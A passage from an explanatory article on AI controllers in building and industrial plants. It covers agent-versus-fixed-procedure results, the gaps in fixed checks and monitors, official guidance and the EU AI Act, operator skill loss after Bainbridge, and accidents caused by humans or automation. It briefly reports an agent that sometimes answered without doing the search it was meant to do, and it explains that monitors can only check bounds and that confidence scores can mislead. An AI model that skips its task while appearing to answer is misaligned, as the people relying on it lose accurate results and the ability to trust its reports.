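| Typical response time | 14.2 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Response time at the slow end (95th percentile) | 108.6 seconds | 12.7 seconds |
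| Same evidence found on repeated runs | 61% overlap | Always |

The agent sometimes answered without searching. In the final version, fixed procedures do the searching, while the language model interprets questions when simple rules cannot and explains the results. The accuracy figures are rough because the comparison used only 40 generated questions about the area around one alarm, and another model judged the answers. The case for fixed software is still strong here, because a search with a known procedure does not need a new plan each time. Fu and Gabriel accept that agents remain useful for work that nobody can plan in advance.

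### What fixed checks miss

On the quiet evening, the shutdown would pass a well-built set of checks, because it breaks no written limit and the simulator predicts that the other chiller can carry the load. Engineers could add a rule against relying on a chiller that has tripped twice in a week, but somebody would first have to tell them about the trips. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that their design has the same gap, because their simulator can test a recovery only against faults that somebody has modelled.

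The safety layer in the South Korean trial could also miss risks. Suppose another research group is drying a sample overnight and needs the air to stay as it is. If nobody has touched the plant recently, the layer would let an agent raise the humidity within the permitted range, which would spoil the experiment. A person in the building would probably have seen a note on the chamber door.

Crude limits can sometimes protect against dangers that nobody has named. If the chiller controller may choose a water temperature between 42°F and 45°F but may not switch chillers on or off, it cannot make the mistake on the quiet evening, even though no rule mentions trips. This is a good reason to start with very narrow limits. But the owner gives up some energy savings, and each time the limits widen, the controller may violate another constraint that the old limits happened to enforce.

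More sophisticated monitoring doesn't fully solve the problem. NCC Group notes that software that could always identify the right action could run the plant itself, so a monitor can usually only check that an action is within safe bounds. Some AI models also output confidence scores, but NCC Group warns against treating them as probabilities. A controller with no information about the clinic can still assign a high confidence score to shutting down the clinic's spare chiller.

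### Official guidance

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on using AI in industrial equipment. CISA, an American agency, led the work with its Australian counterpart. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also advise owners to limit how much AI controls equipment without a person in the loop, and to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

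The agencies recognise that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in data and that capturing them requires operators' expertise. They also warn that when AI controls equipment directly, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. A person in the loop is therefore useful only if the process is slow enough for them to act. An operator usually has minutes to respond to a problem in a chilled-water loop, but an electrical fault may require a response within a fraction of a second, which only an automatic device can provide.

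NCC Group reaches broadly similar conclusions for nuclear sites, though its report is advice to the regulator and does not set rules. British nuclear operators must reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable. NCC Group considers it very unlikely that anyone could build enough confidence in an AI component alone, so a safety case would have to show that the whole system around it can cope with the component's failures. It thinks the most realistic arrangement is for a person to approve key decisions, and that this person should be able to do the task without the AI. It says an operator could also argue that using AI removes a greater risk than it adds, for example by keeping workers away from radiation.

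The European Union is the only one of these authorities with binding rules written specifically for AI, and its main rules are not yet in force for critical infrastructure. The EU's AI Act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), an article by the law firm Lewis Silkin, an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

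Many controllers may not be subject to these duties. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the category covers only AI systems meant for use as a "safety component" in digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A system that cools a clinic probably falls outside it, since cooling is not on the list.

The meaning of "safety component" therefore matters. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, would define the term broadly. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a system could qualify because its purpose is to prevent harm, or because its failure would endanger health, safety or property. On the second test, software meant only to save energy at a district heating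 plant could count if a mistake would leave people dangerously cold. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that having a person involved would not exempt a system, which seems sensible because the person may miss the mistakes that matter.

### The ironies of automation

All this guidance relies on operators who can judge what the controller does and take over when it fails. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that is a problem. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest.

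Operators also gradually learn how a plant behaves by running it, trying something and seeing what happens. Once a machine does the routine work, they get less of this practice. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have that experience.

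Suppose five operators at a chiller plant together used to start or stop a machine four times a day, or 1,460 times a year. If a controller takes over 99% of these decisions, about 15 a year are left, or three for each operator. A new operator would need decades to get the practice that earlier operators got in a few months. New operators would also have fewer unstated limits to pass on, because much of that knowledge came from doing the work.

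Having an operator watch the controller does not make up for this. Bainbridge cited research showing that people can pay close attention to a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. A good controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it can compensate no further. The operator then takes over a plant already in trouble, without the knowledge of recent events that someone running it by hand would have. Bainbridge noted that process operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing.

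Her remedies included letting operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift and training them on simulators, although a simulator cannot prepare people for a fault that nobody has foreseen. Manual practice need not give up much of the benefit of automation. If a chiller controller saves 9% and operators run the plant one day in seven, the saving falls to about 7.7%, assuming they do as well as the old program did. In a plant where mistakes are dangerous, though, manual practice carries some risk.

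### Measuring lost skill

Airline pilots provide some of the best evidence, because they use a lot of automation and researchers can test them in simulators. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues reported on 16 pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the aircraft well, even though they said they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Those who let their minds wander while the automation was flying tended to do worse.

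An industrial operator's work is mostly of this second kind. After years away from the analogue panel, the operator may still turn the knob skilfully but may no longer notice that a reading looks wrong.

Doctors who use AI may lose some skill too. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

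That is a large drop for experienced doctors in a short time, but AI may not have caused all of it. The researchers did not assign patients at random, and the clinics did more colonoscopies in total in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The study also doesn't show how well the same doctors did with AI, which matters if the AI is nearly always available.

Beginners may be harmed more, because they have not yet built up the skill. Hamsa Bastani led a study of nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without it, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without help. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm. Something similar might work in a control room, such as having trainees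 choose a setting before they see the controller's choice. This would also give engineers a record of where trainees and the controller disagree.

None of these studies measured power-plant or cooling-plant operators. Bainbridge's argument makes it likely that they lose skill in the same way, but it gives no estimate of how fast or of how much manual practice would prevent the loss.

### When the operators are wrong

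Keeping people in charge is also risky, because their habits and judgements can cause accidents. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the water escaping from the reactor's cooling system. The operators had been trained never to let one particular tank fill completely. Its level was rising, so they thought the system had too much water and cut the flow back. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have remained a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

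The rule about the tank was sensible in normal operation. An engineer who had interviewed the operators beforehand would probably have recorded it as an important limit, and a controller that learned from their past actions would have copied it. Experts can therefore have real knowledge that still badly misleads them in conditions they have not met before.

People can also do harm by overruling a machine. On 1 July 2002, an airliner and a cargo plane were on a collision course over Überlingen in Germany. An automatic warning system instructed the airliner's crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. An air traffic controller, unaware of this, told the airliner to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller, the cargo crew followed the warning system's instruction, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. Confusing rules about which instruction to follow contributed to the accident, but the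 warning system had better information than the controller.

Automation has also improved safety in cases where people could not have acted. American F-16 fighters carry a system that takes over and pulls up when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and the US Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had passed out. The system has complete authority over the aircraft, but only in the last moments before a crash, when there is almost never a good reason to keep descending. Its designers had to keep it from interfering when pilots flew low on purpose, because pilots would have switched off a system that interfered.

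Waymo reports that its robotaxis, which handle a wide range of driving tasks, have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If a controller is already safer overall, delaying its use until it can be given everything an operator knows could therefore lead to avoidable deaths. This argument is strongest where there are many comparable trips to count. A single power station has too few serious emergencies for anyone to compare a controller with human operators directly, so its owner has to rely more on simulated faults.

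The operators should face those faults as well. If they reject a proposal, the engineers can run both the proposal and the operators' choice in the simulator to see which turns out better. The rejection may reveal a missing limit, or it may protect the plant against something that no longer happens. If the simulator leaves out whatever worries the operators, it will wrongly favour the controller, so the engineers need to hear the operators' reasons before trusting the result.
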